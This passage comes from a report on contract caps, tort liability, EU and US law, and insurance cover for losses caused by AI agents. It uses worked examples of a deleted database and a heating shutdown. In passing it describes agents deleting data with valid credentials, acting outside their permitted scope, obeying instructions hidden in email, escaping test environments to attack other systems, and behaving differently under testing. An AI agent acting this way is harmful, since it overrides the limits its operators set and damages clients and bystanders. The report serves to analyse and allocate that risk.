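The wholesaler's $600,000 consists of $60,000 for emergency staff, $210,000 for rebuilding the data, $100,000 in compensation to its own customers for late deliveries, and $230,000 in lost profit. The amounts are invented, but all four kinds of loss are plausible after a deletion.

Supplier-friendly terms provide the service "as is", cap liability at one year's fees and exclude recovery for indirect loss or lost data. The buyer-friendly terms include the sample clause and set no cap on data loss. As a compromise, Morgan Lewis suggests leaving ordinary defects under the general cap and setting separate or higher caps for specific risks. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) also describes a "supercap", a multiple of the general cap, as a middle ground. The compromise here sets a supercap of three years' fees for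 data loss and excludes lost profit.

| | Supplier-friendly | Compromise | Buyer-friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about the agent's actions | None | Supplier pays for actions outside the schedule | Supplier pays for actions outside the schedule |
| Emergency staff, $60,000 | Does not count | Counts | Counts |
| Rebuilding data, $210,000 | Does not count | Counts | Counts |
| Customers' compensation, $100,000 | Does not count | Counts | Counts |
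| Lost profit, $230,000 | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |
| Losses that count | $0 | $370,000 | $600,000 |
| Cap | $120,000 | $360,000 | None |
| **Service firm pays** | **$0** | **$360,000** | **$600,000** |
| **Wholesaler bears** | **$600,000** | **$240,000** | **$0** |

The cap makes no difference under the supplier-friendly terms. Even if the wholesaler could prove that the service firm had been negligent, only the $60,000 for emergency staff would clearly be recoverable, which is half the $120,000 cap. If the supplier instead warranted that the service would match its documentation and didn't exclude lost data, the wholesaler might prove a breach and claim $270,000 for staff and rebuilding. The cap would then reduce the payment to $120,000.

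Under the compromise, the wholesaler recovers the full $600,000 only if the firm agrees both to cover lost profit and to remove the cap. Covering lost profit alone leaves the recovery at $360,000, and removing the cap alone adds only $10,000.

The wording of the cap can matter as much as the multiple. A cap based on fees *paid* in the previous 12 months is small at the start of a contract. If the wholesaler pays monthly and the deletion happens after two payments, the fees paid total $20,000 and the supercap is $60,000. National Law Review refers to amounts "paid or payable", which is better for the client, and a fixed minimum would be safer still. The parties should also state whether the supercap includes the general cap or is added to it, and whether each incident has its own limit or all incidents in a year share one.

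Backups can also change how much each side bears. Suppose the contract required the wholesaler to keep a nightly copy that the agent couldn't reach, and that this copy would have cut the cost of rebuilding from $210,000 to $30,000. If the wholesaler failed to keep it, the service firm can argue that it doesn't owe the extra $180,000. If that argument succeeded, the losses that count under the compromise would fall to $190,000, and the wholesaler would bear $410,000.

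### What a higher cap costs the supplier

Suppliers have good reason to resist high caps, because one fault can affect many clients at once. Suppose the service firm has 200 clients like the wholesaler, so its yearly revenue is $24 million. If a faulty update makes the agent delete every client's database, the firm would owe $72 million under the compromise and $120 million under the buyer-friendly terms. Either amount would probably make it insolvent, and most clients would recover only part of what they were owed. A small company's promise of unlimited liability may therefore be worth less to its clients than a limited promise it can afford to keep.

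A low cap, however, weakens the supplier's reason to prevent the loss. Suppose each client has a 2% chance per year of losing its database in this way, and an approval gate that would prevent the deletion costs the firm $5,000 per client per year. The gate is worth buying because it avoids an expected annual loss of $12,000 per client. If the firm would owe $360,000 for each deletion, the gate saves it an average of $7,200 per client per year, so it buys the gate. If the firm would owe at most $120,000, the gate saves it only $2,400, and it has no financial reason to buy the gate apart from the risk of losing customers. The cap has to exceed $250,000 before the gate pays for itself.

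The service firm can rarely pass the loss on to the model provider. If it pays $3 million a year for the model on terms like Anthropic's, it could recover at most $3 million of the $72 million, and it might recover nothing because the model comes "as is". A service firm that agrees to a higher cap with its clients should assume that it will pay the difference itself, and check that its insurance covers an agent's mistakes.

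## Harm to third parties, and whether liability should follow control

A liability cap in a contract limits what its signatories can claim from each other, but an agent can also harm people who did not sign it. Suppose a landlord hires a service firm whose agent controls the boilers in the landlord's blocks of flats through an online building-control platform. On a freezing weekend, the agent switches off the heating in one block to save gas. The pipes burst, and the water ruins $300,000 of the tenants' belongings and $200,000 of stock in the shop next door. The tenants have contracts with the landlord but not with the service firm, and the shop has no contract with any of the companies.

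### Why outsiders can sue despite the contract

A contract binds only those who agree to it, a principle lawyers call privity. The shop never agreed to the service firm's liability cap, so the cap can't reduce the shop's claim. Privity once worked against outsiders too, because courts generally held that a manufacturer owed a duty of care only to its own customer. New York's highest court rejected that limit in *MacPherson v Buick* (1916). Buick had sold a car to a dealer, and a defective wheel made by another company collapsed and injured the dealer's customer. Buick had to pay because a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect.

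A third party's claim for harm is usually based on negligence today. In California, for example, people are responsible for injuries they cause others through a lack of ordinary care or skill, according to an analysis by the state's legislature.

An outsider who can sue may still lose, because courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss without injury to the claimant or damage to its property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused compensation for this reason to businesses that lost trade after a leak drove residents away. The shop can therefore claim for its soaked stock, but a café that loses a week's trade while engineers close the street probably can't claim anything. This limit matters because much of the damage that agents do is financial. For example, drivers who found no booking after the PocketOS deletion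 would mostly have to rely on their contracts with the rental firms.

The contract between the landlord and the service firm decides who reimburses whom, but it doesn't change what the shop receives. Suppose a court orders the landlord to pay the shop $200,000 because the landlord let the agent control the boilers without setting a minimum temperature. If the agent's actions also put the service firm in breach of contract, the landlord can claim the money back from the firm, but only up to the contract's liability cap. A $60,000 cap would leave the landlord bearing $140,000. If the contract instead included an uncapped indemnity for outsiders' claims, the landlord would bear nothing, provided the service firm could pay.

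### What EU law adds

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defective product even if they were careful, and no contract can limit what they owe the injured person. It applies to products marketed or first used after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*), and member states have until that day to write it into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*).

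Software counts as a product under the directive, even if customers only access it online. The directive doesn't cover services as such, but a firm that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so the service firm is probably liable if it built the agent itself. The model provider may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. If both are liable, the tenants could claim their whole loss from either company. An attacker's involvement would not reduce the claim. If a hidden instruction in an email made the agent switch off the boilers, and the agent was defective because it followed that instruction, the manufacturer would still owe the full amount.

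The directive covers only harm to individuals, and only some of that:

| Loss | Recoverable under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A tenant's injury or ruined furniture | Yes |
| A laptop that a tenant uses for both work and leisure | Yes |
| Family photos on the laptop | Yes, unless the tenant can restore them at no cost |
| Work files on the laptop | No |
| The shop's stock | No |
| The café's lost trade | No |
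| The landlord's own records, if the agent deletes them | No |

The directive would therefore not have entitled PocketOS or its customers to compensation for their missing data. Businesses have to rely on their contracts and on national negligence law.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered fault-based claims by businesses as well as individuals. In some cases it would have let courts presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for liability rules after incidents involving agents, some of them during testing. The product directive may not cover harm from such tests, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never marketed the product or put it into service.

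### California's rule and the proposals in Congress

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in its defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts notes that the rule took effect on 1 January 2026 and calls it narrow. Its sponsor, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, seems to have been thinking mainly of chatbots, since her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) mentions cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm. But the statute's wording also covers agents.

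A defendant may still dispute causation or argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. The defendant may also argue that others share the fault, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. The landlord, the service firm and the platform could therefore blame each other for the burst pipes. The service firm couldn't say the agent acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody would have expected the agent to switch off the heating in a frost. That argument is weak for a company that had been warned. Railway, for example, would have struggled to call the PocketOS deletion unforeseeable, since a customer had reported a similar loss days earlier.

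The SAFE AI Act proposed in the US Congress would go much further by making AI developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). As of 4 December 2026 it was only a discussion draft, with one Republican among its three sponsors, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Representative Lori Trahan has also proposed a CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

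In the heating case, the SAFE AI Act's rule would place liability on the model provider, the company furthest from the boilers. The model provider's liability would depend largely on the meaning of "unintended". If the landlord had told the agent to cut the gas bill by any means, the model provider could argue that the agent did what its user intended.

### The case for making the cheapest preventer pay

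Guido Calabresi, in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. He would therefore place liability on the "cheapest cost avoider". Applied to agents, the argument has four premises:

1. One company can prevent the harm more cheaply than any other.
2. Courts and the company itself can tell which one it is.
3. That company can pay for the harm.
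4. Having to pay will lead it to take the precaution.

If all four hold, making a different company liable means that either the accident happens or somebody spends more than necessary to prevent it.

Ronald Coase's "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960) argues that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would agree on the cheapest precaution whoever was liable. A liable landlord, for instance, would pay the platform to add a minimum temperature. But bargaining does have costs, so the law has to choose who is liable. That choice matters most when the victims are strangers, since the shop can't negotiate with a platform it has never heard of.

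In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) apply this reasoning to AI, drawing on Steven Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987). They add that when several parties can each reduce the harm, any party that doesn't face liability will tend to do too little to reduce it. In their view, no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability for the different parts of an agent system.

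### The Hand formula with three precautions

A test for whether a precaution is worth its cost comes from *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the attendant who should have been aboard was ashore. To decide whether the barge's owner had been careless, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of keeping an attendant aboard with the expected loss from leaving the barge empty:

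> take the precaution if B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss. If a precaution only reduces the risk, P should be the reduction in probability.

Suppose the chance of a burst-pipe accident like this one is 2% a year and the loss is $500,000, so the expected loss is $10,000 a year. The platform, the service firm and the landlord could each take one precaution:

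| Precaution | Company | Cost per year | Yearly probability falls to | Expected loss avoided | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse commands that would let a building freeze | Platform | $300 | 0.2% | $9,000 | Yes |
| Have a person approve every boiler shutdown | Service firm | $3,200 | 0.4% | $8,000 | Yes |
| Send a caretaker round on every freezing day | Landlord | $12,000 | 0.2% | $9,000 | No |

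The platform's precaution is the cheapest because it can write the rule once for all its customers. The service firm's precaution also passes the test, but once the platform's rule is in place, the remaining expected loss is only $1,000 a year, so spending $3,200 on approvals would be wasteful. A court that judged each company separately, as if the others had done nothing, would find both the platform and the service firm careless, whereas under the cheapest-preventer argument only the platform would be liable.

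### Control that several companies share

The first premise fails if the best protection requires action by two companies. Suppose the platform's rule stops only 40% of the dangerous shutdowns, because many buildings have no working temperature sensor. The cost of prevention plus the remaining expected loss is then $6,300 a year with the rule alone, $5,200 with approvals alone, and $4,700 with both, assuming that the person approving shutdowns still catches four in five of the dangerous ones that get past the rule. Making only the platform liable would leave the service firm with little reason to pay for approvals.

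When several companies could have helped prevent the harm, negligence law can hold each to the precautions worth taking given what the others should do. The EU directive instead lets the victim claim full compensation from any liable company, which can then seek a share from the rest. This is better for the victim, but how well it encourages prevention depends on how the companies divide the compensation afterwards.

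Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a rival rule that whoever accepts an output and acts on it is responsible, because they could have refused it. The model only suggests a command, so the firm whose software sends the command is responsible. This is the opposite of the SAFE AI Act's approach, and it suits a service firm that can easily check every command. But the platform also accepts the command and could have refused it, so the rule doesn't single out one company either. A company that can refuse an output also may not be able to recognise a bad one. If an update makes a model misread temperatures, the model provider may be able to find the fault far more easily than the thousands of firms using the model.

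### Missing records

Even if one company could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, a court may be unable to tell which one. The agent may have misjudged the weather, obeyed an instruction hidden in an email, or relied on the landlord's outdated list of empty buildings. If the service firm kept no log of what the agent read, it may be impossible to find out which of these happened.

The EU directive eases this problem for victims. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the victim need only show that a defect is likely, without having to explain how the AI works.

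However, a company can disclose only the records it has. The directive presumes a defect if a product lacks logging that the law requires, but the AI Act's logging duties won't cover most business agents, so a firm might gain by keeping few records. The presumptions also don't show which of two liable companies made the mistake, so a company that expects to seek reimbursement should require its suppliers by contract to keep logs.

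Liability also has to be predictable before an accident to affect what companies do. Hand conceded in *Moisan v Loftus* (1949) that courts almost never have the statistics to estimate the probability in his formula. Repeated testing can supply some of these statistics for agents, though an agent may behave differently in tests than at work. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested a simpler test, which asks which party is best placed to compare the costs and act on the result. A court could answer that for a whole class of cases without calculating anything. For a dangerous command on a building platform, the answer would usually be the platform or the firm running the agent, not the tenant.

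### Companies that cannot pay

In "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986), Shavell showed that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful. Suppose the service firm has assets of $50,000. It can't lose more than that, so the approvals, which cut the probability of an accident by 1.6 percentage points, save it an average of only $800 a year. It won't spend $3,200 on them. If it alone were liable for the whole loss, it would need assets of more than $200,000 for the approvals to save it more than they cost.

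Zhang and Xu suggest that providers of high-risk agents might have to carry insurance or post a bond, a sum set aside for claims, before they get guaranteed access to accounts. This makes it more likely that claims will be paid, but it can keep small suppliers out of the market. It encourages care only if the premium or the bond depends on the provider's precautions.

Another way to protect the victim is to make a larger company liable as well. The landlord would then have a reason to hire only service firms with adequate insurance. If every liable company is insolvent, the EU directive lets member states pay victims from a compensation scheme, preferably one that doesn't use public money. Such a scheme helps prevent accidents only if riskier companies contribute more.

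The directive also allows a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its own product to agree not to seek reimbursement from that firm if the software proves defective. Broadly, a small firm has fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover or total assets of no more than €10 million. The agreement may save the firm from bankruptcy, but it also weakens the firm's reason to prevent defects. The injured person can still claim directly from the firm.

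### Companies that pass the loss on

A company with enough bargaining power can pass its liability to another company by contract. Suppose the tenants recover $300,000 from the model provider under a rule like the SAFE AI Act's. The service firm would have to reimburse the provider if it had promised to cover outsiders' claims, as OpenAI's 2025 terms required of businesses building on its models. The EU directive's ban on limiting liability by contract doesn't prevent this, because the ban protects only the injured person.

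Under Coase's argument, such a transfer may be harmless or even useful. If the service firm can prevent the accident more cheaply, it should bear the loss. If it can't, it should refuse the indemnity or demand a lower price. This argument is convincing when two large companies negotiate as equals. But a service firm that pays $40,000 a year for a model on the provider's standard terms can't realistically demand anything, and shifting the loss to that firm gives the provider less reason to fix a fault that only the provider can fix.

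Lawmakers could limit how far contracts can shift liability. Most US states already do so in construction, where a subcontractor's promise to cover a contractor for the contractor's own negligence is often void. A similar rule for agents would let a model provider shift the cost of its customers' mistakes but not the cost of its own.

### One fault at many firms

Suppose a faulty model update could make the agents of 1,000 landlords switch off the heating during the same cold spell, causing a total loss of $500 million. If a $1 million test of the update cut the yearly probability of such a failure by half a percentage point, it would avoid an expected loss of $2.5 million. The test would cost $1,000 per landlord, probably far less than each would have to spend to find the fault alone. This strengthens the first premise, because one company can protect all the landlords at once.

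But the third premise becomes weaker. A model provider with assets of $100 million can't lose more than that, so the test saves the provider an average of only $500,000 a year, half of what the test costs. The largest providers could pay for the whole loss, but many smaller ones could not. An insurer that covers many of the affected firms faces the same accumulation of claims.

The EU directive may make such claims easier to prove. A court can treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If courts apply this to copies of a model, the first tenant to win could spare thousands of others from proving the defect again. The provider at fault would then be held liable more reliably, but it would also run out of money sooner.

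### An allocation by type of failure

Zhang and Xu's model of who should control an agent's access to an online account also bears on liability. If users could appoint any agent they liked, the firm supplying the agent would invest too little in safety, because part of the harm would fall on others. The authors say that their model doesn't yield a unique liability rule. They nevertheless propose that responsibility fall on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk, and divide it like this:

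| Party | Mainly responsible for |
|---|---|
| Agent provider | Actions outside the agreed scope; unsafe automation under its control; privacy breaches by the agent; missing logs; misleading claims of compliance; ignoring a user's limits or revocation |
| Host platform | Arbitrarily excluding certified agents; favouring its own products in the name of security; rejecting valid credentials; refusing access without a logged reason; negligence in basic authentication or interface security |
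| Account holder | Intentionally authorising a malicious agent; giving fraudulent instructions; using a sound agent for unlawful acts; knowingly overriding required warnings |
| Independent certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt reviews; unmanaged conflicts of interest; failing to update standards after known risks; ignoring its own published procedures |

When control is shared, dividing responsibility by type of failure works better than making one party responsible for everything. Making the agent provider responsible for missing logs also removes the advantage it would gain from keeping few records.

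The division suits consumer accounts better than business systems. It makes account holders responsible only for intentional or knowing misconduct, so a client that carelessly leaves a powerful token within an agent's reach, as PocketOS did, bears no responsibility. But a business can manage its own credentials and should answer for them. The division also omits the model provider, which may be a different company from the agent provider.

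In the heating case, the service firm would be responsible if switching off the boilers was outside the agent's agreed scope. The platform would be responsible only if the missing temperature limit counted as negligence in "interface security", which is doubtful. Yet the platform could have prevented the accident for $300 a year, less than a tenth of what the service firm's approvals would cost. For business systems, the host should therefore also be responsible if it fails to block a foreseeable, destructive command when it could do so cheaply.

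## When an agent's mistake counts as an insured loss

Under the compromise contract for the wholesaler's deleted database, the service firm owes $360,000 and the wholesaler bears the other $240,000. An insurer will pay either company's share only if that company's policy lists the event, and much of the policy wording in use dates from before firms let AI agents change live systems.

### Four policies and what triggers them

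A policy's trigger is the event that has to happen before the insurer pays. Four common business policies might cover an agent's mistake:

| Policy | Typical trigger | What the insurer pays for |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | An accident that injures someone or damages their physical property; separately, wrongs such as defamation | Outsiders' claims against the policyholder |
| Cyber | A security event such as unauthorised access; in many policies, also an unplanned system failure | The policyholder's recovery costs and lost income, and some outsiders' claims |
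| Technology errors and omissions ("errors policy") | A claim that the policyholder's negligent work caused a loss | The claimant's financial loss and the cost of defending the claim |
| Property | Physical loss of, or damage to, the policyholder's own property | Repair, replacement and income lost in the meantime |

Professional liability insurance works like an errors policy but covers firms such as accountants and architects.

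A liability insurer pays only what the policyholder legally owes. If the service firm's contract frees it from responsibility for lost data, the firm owes the wholesaler nothing, so its errors insurer pays nothing, whatever the policy's limit. A client that accepts such a contract can't count on the supplier's insurance to cover lost data, even if it has seen the insurance certificate.

The same incident can also fall under different policies depending on how the injured company describes it. According to *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, cover usually depends on the legal nature of the claim, not the technology involved. A complaint that the agent did its job badly would likely fall under the errors policy, and a complaint that it exposed customers' data under the cyber policy.

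### Losses with no attacker

Most cyber policies assume that a security event caused the loss. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix security weaknesses. The agent exploits one of them, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. This loss involves no hacker and perhaps no unauthorised access at the start. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) raises the same problem about the PocketOS deletion, because the agent's token was valid.

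If an agent uses a valid token that nobody authorised it to use, the policyholder can argue that the access was unauthorised, just as it would be if an employee logged in with a colleague's password. Cyber policies often cover such acts by rogue employees. The insurer would reply that the agent was the policyholder's own tool, working from the policyholder's account. A written permission schedule helps the policyholder because it records which access was authorised, but it doesn't help if the agent ruins data it had permission to edit, as the merging agent did.

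Prompt injection involves an attacker but may still not trigger cover. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, treat it as an open question whether injecting instructions into a working AI model counts as unauthorised access to a computer system. The customer who hid refund instructions in her message never entered the retailer's system, and anyone was allowed to write to the address she used.

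A policy that also covers system failures is more promising because it doesn't require an intruder, but coverage still depends on the wording. If the policy covers mistakes by "employees", the parties can argue about whether an agent is one. If it covers only outages, a database that keeps running with the wrong contents may not qualify.

### Silent cover

Silent cover is insurance that neither names nor excludes AI. According to Trout and colleagues, it accounts for most of insurers' exposure to agents. The policyholder may be covered but can't be sure until it makes a claim. The insurer has charged nothing for the risk and can't tell how much has built up, because AI losses are scattered among its cyber, liability and other claims.

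Insurers had the same trouble with cyberattacks. In 2017 the NotPetya malware cost the drug company Merck, by its own estimate, $1.4 billion. Merck claimed under property policies that didn't clearly deal with such an attack, and its insurers refused to pay, citing a war exclusion. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, six years after the attack. By 2020, according to Leung and colleagues, Lloyd's of London was requiring property insurers in its market to state explicitly whether their policies covered cyber losses.

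In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) thinks insurers are now repeating this process with AI, only faster. They can end their policies' silence on AI by agreeing to cover it or by excluding it, and in general liability they have mostly prepared to exclude it.

### The Verisk and Berkley exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), owned by the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms behind most US general liability policies. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to attach three new exclusions, which Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from a trade association of insurance agents, describes:

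| Form | For use with | Harm it excludes if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products sold and work completed | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" means wrongs such as defamation and invasion of privacy.

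The forms define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", such as text, images or code. An agent's model fits this definition because the commands it generates are text or code. Trout and colleagues object that the definition groups agents with simpler systems that produce an answer and wait, even though the two carry very different risks. Some insurers have written their own definitions that name autonomous agents.

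These forms make little difference when an agent deletes a client's data. ISO's standard general liability policy has not counted electronic data as tangible property since 2001, and since 2004 it has also excluded claims for lost data. The new exclusions matter more when an agent causes physical harm, as with the burst pipes.

The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for errors, directors' and officers', and fiduciary policies. It applies to claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, a post on the law firm blog Policyholder Pulse, quotes Berkley's definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions. Read literally, that covers fraud filters and sales forecasting tools that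 companies used long before ChatGPT. According to the law firm Lathrop GPM, absolute exclusions also remove coverage for inadequate AI training or controls and for failure to notice that someone else's content was made by AI.

The Berkley exclusion is more dangerous for clients because it can appear in the supplier's errors policy. The wholesaler may never see that policy, but if it contains an absolute exclusion, the wholesaler can recover only as much of its $360,000 claim as the service firm can pay from its own funds.

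### Forms filed, approved and attached

An exclusion applies only once an insurer attaches it to a policy. In most US states, the insurer must first file the exclusion form with the regulator, which may approve or refuse it. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from Big "I", calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer might use only for risky customers, or not at all.

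Rosanes (2026) reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. Chubb, Travelers and AIG were among the insurers that had filed such exclusions by April.

Regulators have seldom objected. According to Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings, they approved just over 41% of forms filed between 1 January and 21 April and refused under 1%, so most of the rest were probably still pending. Trout and colleagues put approvals at over 80%. Regulators' reasons for refusing forms included overly broad language and a missing definition of generative AI.

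Nobody seems to know how many policies carry the exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, said he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) bases its headline on the same count of 2,369 filing records, which doesn't show how many policies carry the exclusion. A record in force means that an insurer may use a form in one state, and the form could be on no policies or on fifty thousand.

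In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Hinton (2026) reports Erin Kenneally's view that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it, and that many companies have lost cover without knowing it. Kenneally's company aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk. The filings are consistent with the first claim, at least for general liability. The second may also be true, since exclusions arrive in renewal papers that few customers read closely, but showing it would require counting the exclusion forms attached to policies.

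A company can at least check its own policies for generative AI exclusions, including any umbrella and excess policies, which start paying when the main policy reaches its limit. About 40% of the generative AI exclusions in the Insuraviews data applied to these policies. A firm with a $1 million main policy and $9 million of excess cover could therefore be insured for only the first $1 million of an AI loss.

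### Why cyber insurers have mostly kept AI in

In August 2026, Reuters reported that cyber insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policy wording after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI agents had left controlled test environments and attacked other companies' systems. The insurers were mostly clarifying how existing terms apply to AI instead of adding exclusions. QBE's head of cyber called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk".

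The difference makes commercial sense. A company buys general liability insurance for falls, fires and faulty goods, so it may hardly notice losing AI cover that neither it nor the insurer had priced. It buys cyber insurance because technology goes wrong. The broker Aon expects nearly 20% of cyberattacks to involve generative AI by 2027, and a cyber policy that excluded AI would not cover those attacks.

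Cyber insurers can also correct a mistake in their pricing or wording sooner than general liability insurers can. A cyber policy usually covers incidents discovered, or claims made, during the policy year, and the insurer can change the price and wording at the next renewal. A general liability policy typically covers harm that happens during the policy year, even if the claim comes much later, so the insurer may still be paying claims in 2032 under wording it used in 2026.

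A third reason is that a cyber policy may already leave out an agent's mistake, without mentioning AI, if it requires a security event. General liability insurers cover almost any accident unless an exclusion applies, so they need an exclusion to avoid AI losses. Salangsang describes new cyber endorsements (amendments to a policy) confirming that a security failure caused by AI is still a security failure, but these don't help a policyholder whose loss involved no security failure.

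Reuters also reported that some insurers were discussing two targeted exclusions. One would exclude losses that a single AI model or platform causes at many companies at once. The other would exclude losses from an agent that works as designed but makes a costly decision, which some insurers may classify as a non-cyber event. Cyber insurance would then not cover the policyholder for such losses, which involve no attacker.

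### The deleted database, policy by policy

Of the wholesaler's $600,000 loss, $500,000 is its own costs and lost profit, and $100,000 is compensation to its customers. Suppose the agent deleted the database with its ordinary credential and nobody outside was involved. On typical US wording, the policies would respond like this:

| Policy | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler's property policy | Excluded, apart from a token sum | Nothing physical was damaged, and cover for data is small |
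| Wholesaler's general liability policy | Excluded | Late deliveries are not accidental damage to customers' property, and lost data is excluded |
| Wholesaler's cyber policy, security events only | Disputed | The parties disagree about whether the access was unauthorised |
| Wholesaler's cyber policy, with system failure cover | Mostly paid | An unplanned failure is enough; customers' compensation may remain in dispute |
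| Service firm's general liability policy | Excluded | Data is not tangible property; CG 40 47 would add a second reason |
| Service firm's errors policy, no AI exclusion | Paid if the firm was negligent, up to what it owes | This is the kind of claim the policy exists for |
| Service firm's errors policy, absolute AI exclusion | Excluded | The loss came from using AI |

ISO's standard property form covers at most $2,500 a year for restoring data unless the policyholder buys more. It may not cover even that much after an agent's mistake, because it excludes losses caused by a firm the policyholder hired to maintain its system.

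With system failure cover, the wholesaler could recover up to $500,000 for staff, data and profit. The insurer would subtract the deductible (the part of each loss that the policyholder bears) and usually any income lost in the first hours of the failure. The wholesaler should also check for a sublimit, which is a lower maximum for one kind of loss. Salangsang gives the example of a $5 million cyber policy that pays at most $500,000 for an AI claim.

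The service firm's errors policy may not cover a loss that the wholesaler expects it to cover. The sample clause in the wholesaler's contract makes the firm pay for any action outside the schedule "whether or not the Supplier was at fault". Errors insurers usually cover negligence and often exclude liability that a firm took on only by contract. If the firm had been careful and the agent deleted the database anyway, the insurer could refuse to pay, and the firm would owe $360,000 from its own funds. A client that negotiates a no-fault promise should ask whether the supplier's insurer has agreed to cover it.

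None of these results depends on how badly the agent behaved. If two wholesalers had identical losses, one could recover $500,000 and the other nothing because only the first bought system failure cover.

### How far "arising out of" reaches

The Verisk forms exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI, and Berkley uses the same phrase. Many US courts have read that phrase to require only a loose causal link. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage describes a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply.

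In the heating case, the landlord's general liability policy would normally cover the water damage to the tenants' belongings and the shop's stock. If the policy includes CG 40 47, the insurer will say that the damage arose out of generative AI, because the pipes would not have frozen if the heating had been on. The landlord might reply that it also left the pipes uninsulated and ignored a tenant's warning on Saturday morning, and that it bought the policy to cover such ordinary carelessness.

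Policyholder Pulse sets out the arguments for the landlord. Courts interpret exclusions narrowly and resolve doubts against the insurer. If a lawsuit includes even one claim that the policy might cover, the insurer generally has to defend the whole suit, and that defence can be worth a lot even if the insurer never pays the damages. Courts may also refuse to read an exclusion so broadly that it removes most of the cover. As firms use AI in more of their work, almost any claim will have some connection to it, and a policy that excluded every such claim would be worth little. Policyholder Pulse adds that an exclusion introduced in 2026 suggests earlier policies without one covered AI.

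The blog presents the policyholder's side, and its arguments suit incidental uses of AI better than they suit agents. A contractor whose estimate was one of ten causes has a good case, but the landlord's is weaker because the agent's own command started the accident. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* advises policyholders to negotiate before a loss by asking insurers to drop the phrase "arising out of" or to exempt incidental use and ordinary property damage.

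The service firm's own policies could leave some losses uncovered. Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* notes that software companies rely on errors policies for financial losses, and that these policies exclude bodily injury. Many exclude physical damage too. If a firm's errors policy has both exclusions and its general liability policy includes CG 40 47, neither policy would cover the ruined furniture or a tenant injured by the cold.

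### One loss or many

An agent can repeat a mistake at many clients, and the insurer then has to decide how many losses there were. Most policies have an aggregation clause, which groups related losses into one, with one deductible and one limit. The result can favour either side. Suppose the service firm's errors policy has a deductible of $50,000 per claim, a limit of $2 million per claim and a limit of $10 million per year:

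| What the firm owes | Insurer pays if the claims are separate | Insurer pays if they are one claim |
|---|---|---|
| $360,000 to each of 20 clients | $6.2 million | $2 million |
| $40,000 to each of 200 clients | Nothing | $2 million |

In the first case, grouping the claims costs the firm $4.2 million. In the second, the firm can recover nothing unless the claims are grouped, because each one falls below the deductible.

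Policies often group losses from "related" acts or errors, and parties have fought in court over such words for decades. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Courts often consider how close together the losses were in time and place, but that test helps little with software that works for 200 clients in 30 cities.

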